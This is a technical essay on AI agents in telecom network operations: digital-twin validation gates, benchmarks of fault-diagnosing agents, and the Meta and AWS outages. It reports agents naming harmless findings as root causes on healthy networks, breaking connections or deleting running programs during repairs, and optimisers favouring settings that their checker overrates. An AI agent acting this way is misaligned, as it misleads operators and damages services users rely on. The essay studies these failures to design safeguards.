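The formula needs ordinary ratios, not decibels. Suppose the ratio of signal to amplifier noise is 20 dB, or 100, and the ratio of signal to nonlinear noise is 23 dB, or about 200. Then

1/GSNR = 1/100 + 1/200 = 0.015,

so GSNR is about 67, or 18.2 dB. If the receiver needs 16 dB, the margin is 2.2 dB.

This channel is already at its best power, where amplifier noise is twice nonlinear noise. Raising the power by 1 dB would lower the GSNR to about 18.0 dB, and raising it by 3 dB, to 16.0 dB, right at the limit. An agent that needs more margin has to choose a slower mode, a better route or better equipment.

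The 18.2 dB is also only a prediction. Suppose the twin's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 dB. The channel fails if the twin has overestimated its quality by more than 2.2 dB, so about 1.4% of settings approved with this predicted margin would fail.

An operator can reduce the failures by adding a guard margin, requiring the prediction to exceed 16 dB by a set amount. The table shows the risk for a setting that only just passes, and settings with higher predictions are safer. The last column uses Shannon's formula for the most data a noisy channel can carry to show how much of an 18.2 dB channel's capacity the operator gives up by holding back the margin.

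| Guard margin | Lowest prediction accepted | Chance that a setting at this level fails | Capacity given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 16 dB | 50% | None |
| 1 dB | 17 dB | 16% | 5% |
| 2 dB | 18 dB | 2.3% | 11% |
| 3 dB | 19 dB | 0.1% | 16% |

The example channel passes with a 2 dB guard but not with a 3 dB guard. Real equipment offers only certain speeds, so a channel that just misses the threshold may lose more capacity than the table shows. Improving the twin also lowers the risk. If its standard deviation fell to 0.5 dB, a 1 dB guard would give the same protection as a 2 dB guard does here.

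A standard deviation of 1 dB is realistic. *Synergistic Interplay of Large Language Model and Digital Twin* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the errors of twins for three optical systems, before and after calibrating them with data from the equipment. The last two columns below are calculated from its reported error variances. The failure rates again assume normal errors centred on zero.

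| System | Average error before calibration | Average error after | Standard deviation after | Failures at a predicted margin of 2.2 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory link, 2,200 km | 1.6 dB | 0.4 dB | 0.8 dB | 0.2% |
| Six-node network in the field | 2.9 dB | 0.8 dB | 1.4 dB | 6% |
| Field link, 469 km | 1.8 dB | 0.6 dB | 0.7 dB | 0.1% |

The network with several routes was the hardest to model because it had more unknown parameters. Large operators' networks are far bigger than six nodes, so they may need wider guard margins than results from a single link would suggest.

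Even so, Song and colleagues' twin made useful predictions on this network. In one case, an agent had to move eight signals off a link before an amplifier replacement, onto a path that already carried two others. The twin predicted that every signal would stay above the 18 dB limit and that the two existing ones would change by less than 0.5 dB. The measurements closely matched its predictions. But the agent and the twin worked offline, on data collected from the network, so the test did not show how they cope with a network that changes while they work.

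### Old data and drifting calibration

A twin checks actions against the network as it was when the telemetry arrived. In Lawson and colleagues' ageing test, loss rose by 0.2 dB every five to ten minutes, so a twin with hour-old data would have missed 1.2 to 2.4 dB of added loss.

The remedy is to put an expiry time on each approval. Just before acting, the controller can reread the telemetry and, as Aether does, repeat the check if anything relevant has changed. It can also lock the route against other changes until it has finished, though that could delay an urgent repair.

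Calibration drift is harder to notice, because the telemetry may be fresh while the twin's model of the equipment is out of date. Connectors get dirty, amplifiers age, and a repaired fibre rarely has the same loss as before. Song and colleagues note that most parameters in the field differ from the manufacturers' figures even at the start.

Drift can push all the predictions in the same direction, and a guard margin designed for random errors offers little protection against that. On the 469 km link, for example, the average error before calibration was 1.8 dB, with a variance of only about 0.8. Errors centred on zero with that variance would have averaged less than 0.9 dB, so the twin must have been consistently too high or too low by at least 1.5 dB. If a twin is 1.8 dB too optimistic, a predicted margin of 2.2 dB is really 0.4 dB.

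Operators should therefore compare each prediction with the measurement after the change, and record the error and whether the prediction was too optimistic or too pessimistic. If the average error moves away from zero, they can recalibrate the twin and require human approval for the agent's actions until the twin is accurate again.

### How a search finds the twin's mistakes

Another problem is that an agent that tries many settings on the twin and keeps the best one may favour settings that the twin overrates, as Soldani and colleagues warned about their screening model. The risk grows with each setting the agent tries, even though its instructions don't tell it to exploit the twin's errors.

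Suppose every available setting would actually give 15.5 dB, half a decibel below the required 16 dB, and the twin's prediction errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1 dB. The gate has a 2 dB guard, so it requires a prediction of at least 18 dB. A bad setting therefore passes only when the twin overestimates it by at least 2.5 dB, or 2.5 standard deviations.

| Settings tried | Chance that at least one bad setting passes |
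|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 6% |
| 100 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% |

In practice the errors are not independent, because similar settings depend on the same uncertain parameters. Trying a hundred nearly identical settings is therefore less risky than the table suggests. But if the twin is wrong about a whole group of settings, such as those with high amplifier gain, an optimiser will tend to move towards that group and stay there.

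Lawson and colleagues' loop is vulnerable to this problem because it sends rejected proposals back for another attempt. The risk was probably small in their experiment, for which they report only three modes for Gold and two for Bronze, giving six combinations. It would be larger if the agents could freely adjust the gain of every amplifier on a long route.

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of attempts. An operator can also widen the guard margin as the number grows. In this example, keeping the risk at 0.6% over 100 attempts would take a margin of about 3.3 dB instead of 2 dB. The operator can also check the winning setting with a separate model that the agent could not use during its search. This helps only if the second model has different errors, so it should not rely on the same calibration data. The controller can also move towards the new setting in small steps, measure the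 real channel after each one and roll back if the quality falls short of the prediction.

### A field trial between Shanghai and Hangzhou

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *First Field Trial of LLM-Powered AI Agent for Lifecycle Management*, tested an agent on a 440 km fibre loop in China with six amplifiers and up to 30 wavelengths. Six of the wavelengths were real signals, and the rest were dummies that filled the spectrum.

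During the trial, a real fibre cut occurred between Jiaxing and Shanghai. The agent read the logs and telemetry and located the break in 13 seconds. The researchers also simulated ageing by gradually adding loss. The agent forecast a 5 dB drop in power, calculated the loss on each stretch of fibre within a minute and adjusted the amplifiers. When it followed a workflow written by people, its settings were on average within 0.3 dB of the best found by exhaustive search.

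The trial also shows the value of recalibration. The researchers collected 300 measurements before the cut, 300 after it and 300 after the ageing. The typical error was 1.72 dB for a standard offline model and 0.56 dB for the twin that the agent kept synchronised with the link.

Liu and colleagues describe this twin as a model that the agent updates while it adjusts the amplifiers, but they do not report that it could block an action. In one test, seven language models chose amplifier gains by trying a value, observing the result and trying again, and three of them did about as well as an established optimisation method. Trial and error is acceptable on a link with test signals, but on a commercial link each bad guess could interrupt customers' traffic.

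*First Field-Trial Demonstration of L4 Autonomous Optical Network for Distributed AI Training* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on a similar link, used several agents and completed about 98% of tasks over 40 trials. Part of that network was simulated, and the completion rate does not show how much harm the failures would have done.

*First Demonstration of Multi-Agent LLM System for Million-Scale Optical Link Management* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest deployment. Agents ran for ten weeks on Baidu's data-centre networks, which have millions of optical links. They predicted faults, located them and suggested repairs, and fault incidents fell by more than 60%. People reviewed critical operations, and the system did not use a digital twin. Optical agents may therefore provide much of their benefit without the authority to commit changes.

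### Ericsson's case for a twin in live operation

Ericsson's *Five ways a network digital twin enables safe autonomy* argues that twins should move from network planning into the control loop. Today's automation mostly reacts to problems. For instance, it moves traffic after a cell becomes crowded, which may then overload neighbouring cells. Ericsson wants the twin to track the network continuously and test each action before the controller carries it out. The twin would only advise the controller, which would keep the authority to act.

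Sun's thesis supports the argument that reacting is not enough, because a system that only reacts detects a drop in quality after it has happened. When software adjusts the power on several sections of an optical network, a channel's quality may fall partway through, even if the final settings are better than the original ones. The order of the adjustments matters, so Sun's twin evaluates sequences of several adjustments in advance and judges each by the service with the least margin. With eight sections and three adjustments, it may have to compare up to 512 sequences. On a testbed of commercial equipment, this method reconfigured the network without reducing the margin along the way.

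Ericsson also recognises that a late prediction is useless, so it asks for enough fidelity at the right time scale rather than the highest possible fidelity. This approach suits optical networks, where many changes can wait a minute or two, better than millisecond radio loops, which leave no time to rehearse each action. But a simpler, faster model usually makes larger errors, so the operator needs a wider guard margin.

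The argument is weakest on what Ericsson calls "safe exploration", in which controllers try out alternatives on the twin. These trials are safe because they do not touch the network, but applying the alternative that performs best may not be, for the reason shown in the search example. Ericsson gives no error rates for its twins. It also does not explain what a controller should do when the twin predicts harm, and the twin cannot block a harmful action if the controller can ignore the warning.

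Ericsson proposes to improve the twin by comparing its predictions with what happens on the live network. This is sensible, but the comparison covers only the actions that the controller carries out. The operator discovers a wrongly approved setting when the channel fails, but never discovers wrongly rejected settings that would have let the network carry more data. To find these, the operator can test a sample of rejected settings on spare channels or in a laboratory.

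A twin in live operation also needs other protections. *Toward Agentic Optical Networks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents test their plans on a twin, ask a person to confirm high-risk actions, monitor the network afterwards and return to an earlier validated configuration if the results are bad. Rollback is most useful against the twin's own errors, because it depends on measurements of the real channel. But an operator without out-of-band access should not let an agent change the channel that carries the rollback commands.

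## Tests of AI agents that diagnose network faults

In the optical experiment, the agents detected a problem when the error rate crossed a threshold. Operators often learn of faults from vaguer evidence, such as a ticket about an internet connection that keeps cutting out. Before repairing anything, a person or a program has to work out whether there is a fault, which device has it and what caused it. An agent that starts repairs on its own therefore has to diagnose faults reliably and recognise when nothing is wrong.

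### What earlier tests assumed

Most tests of diagnostic agents have used networks that were broken on purpose. The largest public test as of December 2025 was NIKA, which Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues presented in *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (2025). It contains 640 incidents on emulated networks, built from 54 types of problem such as failed links, wrong routing settings and overloaded servers. An agent has to detect the problem, locate the device and component responsible, and name the root cause. In a test on 150 incidents, GPT-5 detected the problem 89% of the time, located it 69% of the time and named the cause 55% of the time. The smaller GPT-5-mini scored 74%, 36% and 22%.

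The detection figures are hard to interpret because every incident is meant to contain a fault. A program that always reported a fault would score 100%, higher than GPT-5. NIKA can therefore measure missed faults but not false alarms. Its agents also start without a ticket from a user, so it cannot test whether a misleading ticket would make their diagnoses less accurate.

Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026) found in *SADE* that NIKA's software also sometimes failed to create the intended fault, leaving a healthy network that the benchmark recorded as broken. An agent that correctly reported the network as healthy would then have lost marks. In 39 runs on incidents they had set aside for developing their own agent, 17 received the lowest possible score. When they repeated the runs after checking that each fault was present, all 39 received the highest.

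### 200 tickets, many of them wrong

In August 2026, Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues from the same University of Sydney group published *FaulT-Bench*, a benchmark that includes healthy networks and unreliable tickets. It has 200 scenarios, 25 on each of eight networks.

| What the ticket does | Scenarios | Network | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes a real fault accurately | 80 | Faulty | Users cannot reach websites by name, because the service that looks up names has stopped |
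| Reports a fault that does not exist | 72 | Healthy | A gateway supposedly keeps dropping out |
| Blames the wrong device | 24 | Faulty | The ticket blames a switch, but the routing program on a router has stopped |
| Gives the wrong cause | 24 | Faulty | The ticket blames a failed link, but a route is missing |

The networks have between four and 32 devices. The researchers rebuilt five from training labs published by network engineers and took the other three from NIKA. The networks run on Kathará, which uses real routing software, like the emulators in the section on Aether. Each router or computer is a separate container, a small isolated system, and all the containers run on one ordinary workstation. Before the agent starts, the test software creates the fault, if there is one, and confirms it has taken effect. The researchers also confirmed in advance that the networks worked properly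 without faults.

The agent receives the ticket and an overview of the devices and their connections, but not the configuration files. It has 22 tools for testing connections, inspecting interfaces and routing tables, querying services and running commands. Within 20 calls to its language model, it must say whether there is a fault, which device has it, what caused it and how to fix it, but it does not carry out the repair.

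Tseng and colleagues compared three agents:

- Claude Code is Anthropic's general coding agent, here running on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6.
- SADE uses the same model but adds 15 written guides to families of faults, and scripts that scan the network one layer at a time. It submits its answer once the evidence matches a pattern in a guide.
- ReAct, on GPT-5, is a simple loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool and looks at the result.

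Any difference between the first two should come from the guides, scripts and procedure. ReAct differs in both model and design, so its results are harder to explain.

Another language model, GPT-5-mini, marks the answers against the known truth. The outcome score runs from 0 to 1, with 0.7 for the correct diagnosis and 0.3 for the explanation. Separate scores cover the proposed repair and whether the evidence supports the reasoning. In one scenario, a computer's network mask was wrong, so its gateway appeared to be outside its network. Claude Code found the wrong mask and explained its effect, scoring 1.0 for outcome and 0.83 for reasoning.

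The language model that marks the agents' answers can make mistakes, which Tseng and colleagues list among the benchmark's limitations. These mistakes should affect the count of false diagnoses less, because each agent has to state explicitly whether there is a fault.

### The gateway that was not flapping

In ticket 7071, the users of four computers, PC11 to PC14, report that their gateway, the router their computers use to reach other networks, drops out for a few seconds at random. They suspect that an interface on router4 is overloaded or keeps going down and coming back up, and they want it fixed. But the interface is stable, and PC11 can reach the gateway without losing a packet.

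A good investigation of this ticket could be short. The agent tests the connection from all four computers to the gateway, checks that the interface on router4 is up, and reads its error counters. It finds nothing wrong and reports no fault.

Records of the agents' work on healthy networks show that they often disprove the reported symptom, then keep looking until they find something unusual but harmless. They name it as the root cause, citing evidence that is real but unrelated to the complaint. On a network like this one, the harmless finding might be a rule that deliberately blocks traffic between two offices, or a spare interface that someone has switched off.

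Ticket 7071 would be harder to diagnose on a live network than on the benchmark. Suppose the gateway dropped out for five seconds at a time, at random, on average once every ten minutes. A ten-second test would overlap with a dropout only about 2.5% of the time, so a clean result would be very weak evidence that the users were wrong. The agent would have to watch for about half an hour to have a 95% chance of seeing a dropout. Often the best answer would be that the agent has found no fault so far and will keep measuring, but FaulT-Bench requires a yes or a no.

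### Good at finding faults, worse at finding none

The table shows average outcome scores over three runs of each scenario, excluding runs in which the agent gave no answer. The last two rows cover only the 72 healthy networks.

| | SADE | Claude Code | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate ticket | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Wrong device | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Wrong cause | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| No fault | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
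| False diagnoses, as a share of answers | 24% | 11% | 16% |
| No answer | 3% | 8% | 3% |

The agents score close to the maximum when tickets are accurate, and only slightly lower when tickets name the wrong device or cause, because a real fault leaves traces that contradict the ticket. A healthy network has no such traces, so the agent has to decide when it has searched enough to conclude that there is no fault.

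SADE's guides seem to explain both its strength and its weakness here. On NIKA, where agents get no ticket, SADE gave the right answer in 382 of 523 incidents, compared with 271 for Claude Code on the same model. But each guide also describes more conditions that the agent might mistake for a fault, and the rule to submit an answer once a pattern matches may make this worse.

On healthy networks, Claude Code correctly reported no fault in 177 of 216 runs, ReAct in 176 and SADE in 159. Claude Code's lead over ReAct is smaller in these counts than in the percentages because Claude Code ran out of turns more often. An agent that gives no answer won't start a needless repair, but an engineer then has to diagnose the network.

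These rates are also less certain than they would be with 216 independent runs, because each scenario ran three times. If the repeats added no new information, the 95% range would be roughly 14% to 34% for SADE and 4% to 18% for Claude Code.

### How the wording changes the diagnosis

Tseng and colleagues rewrote each of the 72 false tickets in five other styles and ran them on the same healthy networks. The "naive" reporter is urgent and certain of the cause. For ticket 7071, the reporter writes that the router port is "obviously failing" and asks someone to fix or restart it. The "novice" is apologetic and offers no cause. Each remaining version changes one aspect of another, such as its tone or amount of detail.

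| Version of the ticket | SADE: false diagnoses | Claude Code: false diagnoses | ReAct: false diagnoses | Claude Code: no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: technical, suspects a cause | 24% | 11% | 16% | 8% |
| Naive: certain of the cause | 20% | 7% | 20% | 17% |
| Naive, but unsure of the cause | 28% | 51% | 32% | 43% |
| Naive, unsure, with no addresses or device names | 34% | 74% | 45% | 49% |
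| Novice: apologetic, gives no cause | 32% | 20% | 39% | 21% |
| Novice, but with a confident tone | 27% | 19% | 37% | 22% |

A confident false ticket does less harm than a vague one, because if it blames a particular interface, the agent can test that interface and reject the claim. When a ticket says only that "something" keeps cutting out, the agent has no specific claim to disprove, so it keeps searching.

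Claude Code is affected the most. On the version with the least detail, it gave no answer in about half of its runs, and about three quarters of the answers it gave were wrong. It correctly reported that there was no fault in only about 13% of all its runs, compared with about 61% for SADE. An operator that chose Claude Code for its low error rate on well-written tickets could find that it performs much worse on messages written by customers.

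The researchers wrote these tickets themselves because real ones are hard to obtain, so nobody knows how common each style is among the tickets operators receive. But the results suggest that, as a simple precaution, the agent could ask the reporter for a device, address or time before investigating a ticket that names none of these.

A long search is another useful warning sign. When there was a real fault, agents typically needed 13 to 18 tool calls to find it. On the tickets with the least detail, Claude Code averaged 30 calls, even in runs that produced an answer. An operator could have the agent hand over to an engineer when a search runs unusually long, but this would also interrupt some searches for real faults that are hard to find.

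### Newer models and real equipment

OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but nobody appears to have published results for them on FaulT-Bench. The newer models may well be better at recognising a healthy network. The closest evidence comes from a benchmark made by Huawei researchers, but its fault-finding tasks include no healthy networks.

*CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) has 126 fault-finding tasks taken from real maintenance cases on equipment from several manufacturers. Agents request information with the manufacturers' own commands, and the benchmark replays the output that engineers recorded. An answer counts as correct only if it gives every fault, with the exact device, component and cause.

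The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, solved 48% of the tasks, and Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 solved 35%. Human experts solved 81%, taking 40 to 60 minutes per task. The near-perfect scores on FaulT-Bench's accurate tickets therefore don't carry over to equipment and cases like these, though stricter marking explains part of the gap.

Codex scored an average of 75% at naming the type of fault and 64% at locating it. This gap is worrying if an agent will also make repairs, because the right fix on the wrong device may break something that was working. On 19 tasks, Codex's accuracy was 74% when a command showed the fault directly, but 37% when it had to infer the fault from other measurements. Claude Code scored 74% in both cases.

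Even correct answers often rested on incomplete evidence. Codex skipped at least one of the experts' checks in 47 of the 60 tasks it solved. CTBench accepts only one set of commands as evidence, so this count may understate how well Codex supported its answers. Still, an engineer deciding whether to trust a diagnosis needs to see the checks as well as the conclusion.

### Scoring the repair as well as the answer

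Unlike FaulT-Bench, NIKA and CTBench, *NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) lets agents repair the network, and it scores the harm they do in the process. It sets three kinds of task: planning data centre capacity, repairing routing faults, and repairing the rules that control which programs may communicate. The benchmark generates new tasks on demand, which reduces the risk that the answers were in a model's training data.

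In the routing task, the software builds a small network around one router and introduces a fault. It may switch off packet forwarding, disable an interface, change an address, drop traffic or corrupt the routing table. Harder cases combine two of these faults. The agent sees which machines can reach one another and sends one command at a time.

NetArena scores agents separately on correctness, safety and latency. Correctness is whether all the machines can communicate at the end. Safety is whether the agent avoided damage at each step, and an agent loses marks if it breaks a working connection or changes a setting without solving the problem. Latency, in this task, is the number of steps the agent took. An agent can restore the whole network and still fail on safety, for instance by cutting off healthy machines before it finds the right repair.

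Zhou and colleagues saw agents break working connections by assigning wrong addresses. Agents also deleted a running program in a demonstration application, which immediately interrupted its service. The researchers also found that small tests can hide differences in safety between agents. On 150 tasks involving communication rules, two agents looked about equally correct and safe, but on 2,000 tasks one was noticeably less safe.

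Their agents used the older models GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B and averaged 24% correct. In *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (September 2026), Labarta, Pahde and colleagues ran the routing task on ten open-weight models, most of them newer. The weakest, Nemotron-3-Nano-9B, repaired 18% of the networks, and the strongest, Gemma-4-31B, repaired 77%. But 12% to 15% of the networks, depending on the model, had no connection failure to repair. Excluding these, the models repaired 7% to 73%. The models that repaired fewer networks also took more harmful actions.

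Labarta and colleagues also point out that the same command can help, do nothing or cause harm, depending on the state of the network. Restarting an interface may fix one router and needlessly interrupt another. An operator therefore can't rely only on a list of safe and unsafe commands.

NetArena's routing test can also miss damage to a service that its connection tests do not cover. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) checks whether every service already on a busy network still works after an agent's change. In a small pilot, agents damaged none of them, even when they could type any command. Bracciale and colleagues credit the network, which kept each customer's services apart, rather than the agents' caution. The pilot had at most 20 runs for each type of interface, and by the calculation used earlier for Aether, 20 runs without damage are compatible with a damage rate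 as high as 14%.

### What false diagnoses would cost

Suppose an operator receives 1,000 tickets a month, of which 300 (an assumed figure) report faults that do not exist. An agent allowed to act on its own diagnoses would make 72 needless repairs a month at SADE's rate of 24%, or 33 at Claude Code's rate of 11%.

These figures use the standard wording. If all 300 false tickets used the least detailed wording instead, SADE would make about 94 needless repairs and Claude Code about 113. Claude Code would also leave about 147 of the 300 unanswered.

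Many needless repairs would do little direct harm, but restarting a healthy interface disconnects everyone using it. A needless repair may also close the ticket while the user's actual problem, perhaps a faulty laptop, remains. And it leaves the network's configuration slightly different from its engineers' design, which makes the next fault harder to trace.

Needless repairs can also make the agent look better than it is. Suppose SADE's repairs fix 95% of the 700 real faults, roughly in line with its score for proposed fixes, and an automatic check tests whether the network works after each repair. The check would pass after 665 repairs of real faults and 72 repairs of networks that were already working. That is 737 of 772 repairs, or 95%, although only 665, or 86%, fixed anything. An operator that widens an agent's authority after a run of successes should count only repairs where a test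 had already shown a fault.

Reducing the false diagnosis rate to 1% would cut needless repairs to three a month. By the rule of three, an agent would have to pass tests on about 300 different healthy networks without a mistake to support a 1% rate, but FaulT-Bench has only 72 healthy scenarios.

### Why a twin can approve a needless repair

A digital twin used as a validation gate would stop some of these repairs, but only those that would damage the network. Suppose an agent working on ticket 7071 wrongly blames the interface on router4 and proposes to move the four computers to a spare one. The twin applies the change to its copy of the network. All four computers can still reach the gateway, no routes have disappeared and there are no loops, so the change passes.

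The twin correctly predicts that the change is harmless. But the rehearsal tests only what the action would do, so the result would be the same whether or not the original interface was faulty. Validating an action and validating a diagnosis are separate checks, as the table shows for an accurate twin.

| | Repair would be harmless | Repair would cause damage |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis is right | Twin passes a useful repair | Twin blocks the repair, and the fault remains |
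| Diagnosis is wrong | Twin passes a needless repair | Twin blocks the repair |

The operator can close much of this gap by testing the network both before and after the change. The gate would then require the reported symptom to be present before the change and absent after it. A twin can check this for a routing loop, which appears in the current snapshot but not in the corrected one. For ticket 7071, the first test finds a working gateway, so the gate blocks the change.

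This rule would also block some useful repairs. A dirty optical connector or an interface that fails for a few seconds an hour may not appear in a twin built from configurations and occasional snapshots. The agent then needs to measure the live network for long enough to catch the symptom. Until it does, it can leave the network alone, keep measuring and tell the users what it is waiting for. NIKA's developers plan to let agents check repairs with Batfish before applying them. This would help prevent harmful actions, but the diagnosis would still need a separate test.

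False or manipulated telemetry raises the same problem. It can mislead the agent about the fault and, if the twin uses the same data, make the twin appear to confirm the wrong diagnosis.

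## Meta in 2021 and Amazon in 2025: outages in which automated checks failed

A validation gate is software and can itself fail. On 4 October 2021, Meta, then called Facebook, disconnected all its data centres with a maintenance command that an audit tool should have blocked. On 19 October 2025, two copies of a program at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, interfered with each other and erased the internet addresses of a database that many other services needed. One copy had checked its change beforehand, but the result was out of date by the time it made the change.

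Conventional automation caused both outages, and neither involved a language model. AI agents will rely on similar automation to check and carry out their decisions.

### How far the comparison with operators goes

Meta's backbone, the long-distance network that joins its data centres, works much like an operator's transport network, with routers, fibre and central controllers that choose paths. Meta's *10x Backbone* (2025) describes one part that runs to the places where Meta connects with outside carriers. AWS's failure was in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. Operators run DNS too, and the functions of a 5G core have to look up one another's addresses. In all these networks, a central program can send a bad instruction to many machines, and engineers may need the network itself to make repairs.

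The remedies carry over less well to telecoms operators. A cloud company can often move users from a damaged data centre to a healthy one, but an operator can't connect a village's phones to masts in another city. Meta and AWS write much of their own network software and can correct it within days, whereas an operator may have to wait for a manufacturer. Operators also have far more sites to visit if remote access fails, and their networks carry emergency calls.

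### The command that disconnected Meta

Meta's engineers often take part of the backbone out of service to repair a fibre, add capacity or update a router. According to Facebook (2021), during one of these routine jobs, a command meant to assess available capacity worldwide took down every connection in the backbone. The company's systems audit such commands, but a bug kept the audit tool from stopping this one.

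Meta has not published the command or the bug, and Communications of the ACM got no further details when it asked. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the tool wrongly approved the command or detected the danger but failed to block it. An operator would fix the first problem by improving the test and the second by ensuring that no command can run without passing it.

The loss of the backbone then caused a second failure. Meta's smaller facilities, which connect users to the backbone, also house its name servers, the machines that answer DNS queries. These servers announce their addresses to the rest of the internet through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to share information about what they can reach. If a name server loses contact with the data centres, it withdraws its announcement.

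This rule works well when one facility has a bad connection, because queries then go to the others, but it may cause an outage when every facility follows it at once. On 4 October, all the facilities lost contact together and withdrew, so nobody could reach the name servers even though they were still running.

Base stations that keep transmitting after their core network fails can cause the opposite problem for emergency calls. Whether equipment should withdraw from service when it loses contact therefore depends on what its users can do next.

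Engineers at Meta could not reach the data centres over the normal network, and the out-of-band network was also down, for reasons the company's report does not explain. Many of the internal tools for investigating outages failed too, because they needed DNS. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where strict security slowed their entry and the routers were hard to modify even with physical access. The company argued afterwards that this protection was worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

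Restoring the backbone did not end the danger. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have overloaded electrical systems and caused new crashes. The engineers brought services back gradually, using experience from "storm" drills in which they deliberately take a service or a whole region offline. They had never rehearsed losing the entire backbone. The outage lasted about six hours, according to Richard (2022), in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*. (To drain a router is to move traffic off it before working on it.)

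### Amazon's race between two updates

The AWS outage began in DynamoDB, a database service, in the company's Northern Virginia region. Customers' programs find the database through a DNS name, which leads to the addresses of hundreds of load balancers, machines that distribute requests among servers. Software has to update the DNS records as capacity changes.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two kinds of program that do this. A Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers and the share of traffic each should receive, and an Enactor applies it. AWS runs three Enactors in separate groups of data centres so that one can continue if another fails. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that it is newer than the last one applied. The Enactor then applies the plan to each endpoint in turn. Endpoints are the names that customers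 connect to, such as the main regional name and a separate one for IPv6.

Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained the delay in a talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Only one Enactor at a time can hold the lock on an endpoint. The others wait and retry, so each normally gets its turn. That night, one Enactor failed to get the lock several times in a row and fell far behind. The table uses invented plan numbers to show what happened next.

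| Step | Delayed Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in use at the main endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirms that plan 110 is newer than the plan in use | | 109 |
| 2 | Waits and retries on other endpoints | Applies plan 145 everywhere | 145 |
| 3 | Reaches the main endpoint and applies plan 110 without checking again | Finishes and starts deleting old plans | 110 |
| 4 | | Deletes plan 110 because it is much older than 145 | None |

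The check in step 1 was correct when it ran, but its result was out of date by step 3. The clean-up in step 4 also followed its rule correctly, but the rule was based on age, and plan 110, though old, was now in use. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, the main endpoint lost all its addresses. DNS returned an answer containing no addresses instead of an error, and programs could not connect.

### Why people had to repair it

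The Planner was still writing good plans, and the next update should have ended the outage soon, but a safety feature prevented this. When an Enactor switches to a new plan, it also saves a pointer to the previous one so that engineers can roll back quickly. Both steps belong to a single transaction, in which either both succeed or neither does. Because the active plan had been deleted, there was no previous plan to save. The code could not handle an empty pointer, and the whole transaction failed. AWS had three Enactors, which protected it against a broken machine, but they all failed in the same way because none could process this state.

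Engineers identified the DNS problem by 12:38 a.m. Hundreds of alarms had gone off for the DynamoDB team alone. One pointed directly to the cause, but the team took about 15 minutes to find it among the others. Long machine-generated identifiers also made the records hard for tired people to compare. Many of the repair tools depended on a working Enactor. Engineers could have managed without these tools, but fixing some of them first sped up the recovery. They restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., and customers regained access over the next 15 minutes as stored copies of the empty answer expired.

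Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) lists five reliability features that contributed to the failure: multiple Enactors, locks, clean-up, transactions and rollback. Each was reasonable on its own, and the fault appeared only when they interacted in an unlucky order. An operator that tests each safeguard separately could therefore miss a similar fault.

### How a three-hour fault lasted until the afternoon

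The database was unavailable for less than three hours, but the wider disruption lasted more than 14. AWS's virtual servers run on physical machines, and a management program must renew its control of each machine every few minutes. Those renewals needed DynamoDB. When the database returned, the program attempted so many renewals at once that they expired before it could finish, which created more work. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited incoming requests and restarted parts of the program, and new servers began launching again by 5:28 a.m.

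A backlog of network settings then left some new servers without a working connection. The health checks for AWS's load balancers tested these servers too early, removed healthy equipment from service, and put it back when the next check passed. These repeated changes overloaded the health-check system and triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off the automatic failover, which brought the healthy equipment back and ended the connection errors.

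The outage disrupted services far from the database where it began. Some people phoning companies that use AWS's call-centre software heard busy tones or silence, and Heise's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

### Faulty checkers and expired answers

A validation gate can approve a harmful action because its test is wrong, as at Meta, or because the network has changed since the test, as at AWS. These failures need different remedies. Rerunning a faulty audit tool will usually produce the same wrong result. At AWS, repeating the original check just before the change would probably have stopped it, while a more sophisticated check at the original time would have made no difference.

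The chance that an answer has expired grows with the delay. Suppose an operator makes 100 changes an hour, and one in a hundred affects something on which a particular approval depends. There is then, on average, one relevant change an hour. If these changes arrive independently, the chance of at least one within *t* hours is

1 − e^(−t).

That is 1.7% after a minute, 63% after an hour and 99.97% after eight hours. Most of these changes may be harmless, but the original test can't show which ones aren't. An approved change that waits overnight for a maintenance window therefore needs another test, even if the digital twin was perfectly accurate during the first one.

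The recheck and the action must also happen as a single step, or the network can change between them. AWS's locks worked this way. Each group of DNS changes began by deleting the lock record, which had to match exactly what the Enactor expected. If another Enactor had taken the lock, the deletion failed and so did every other change in the group. The check of the plan's age had no such protection. For a change tested on a twin, the controller could compare fingerprints of the network's state, like those Aether keeps, and reject the change if they no longer match.

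A strict rule like this causes more rejections and retries on a busy network. Too many retries can delay an urgent repair, just as repeated failures to get a lock put one of AWS's Enactors far behind.

### A second checker and a mathematical model

As with the optical twin, a second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two tools each miss 5% of harmful commands. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.25% of harmful commands, or one in 400, will get past both. But if both tools use the same incomplete map of the network, and the map causes four fifths of each tool's misses, at least 4%, or one in 25, will get past both, which is little better than the 5% that one tool would miss alone.

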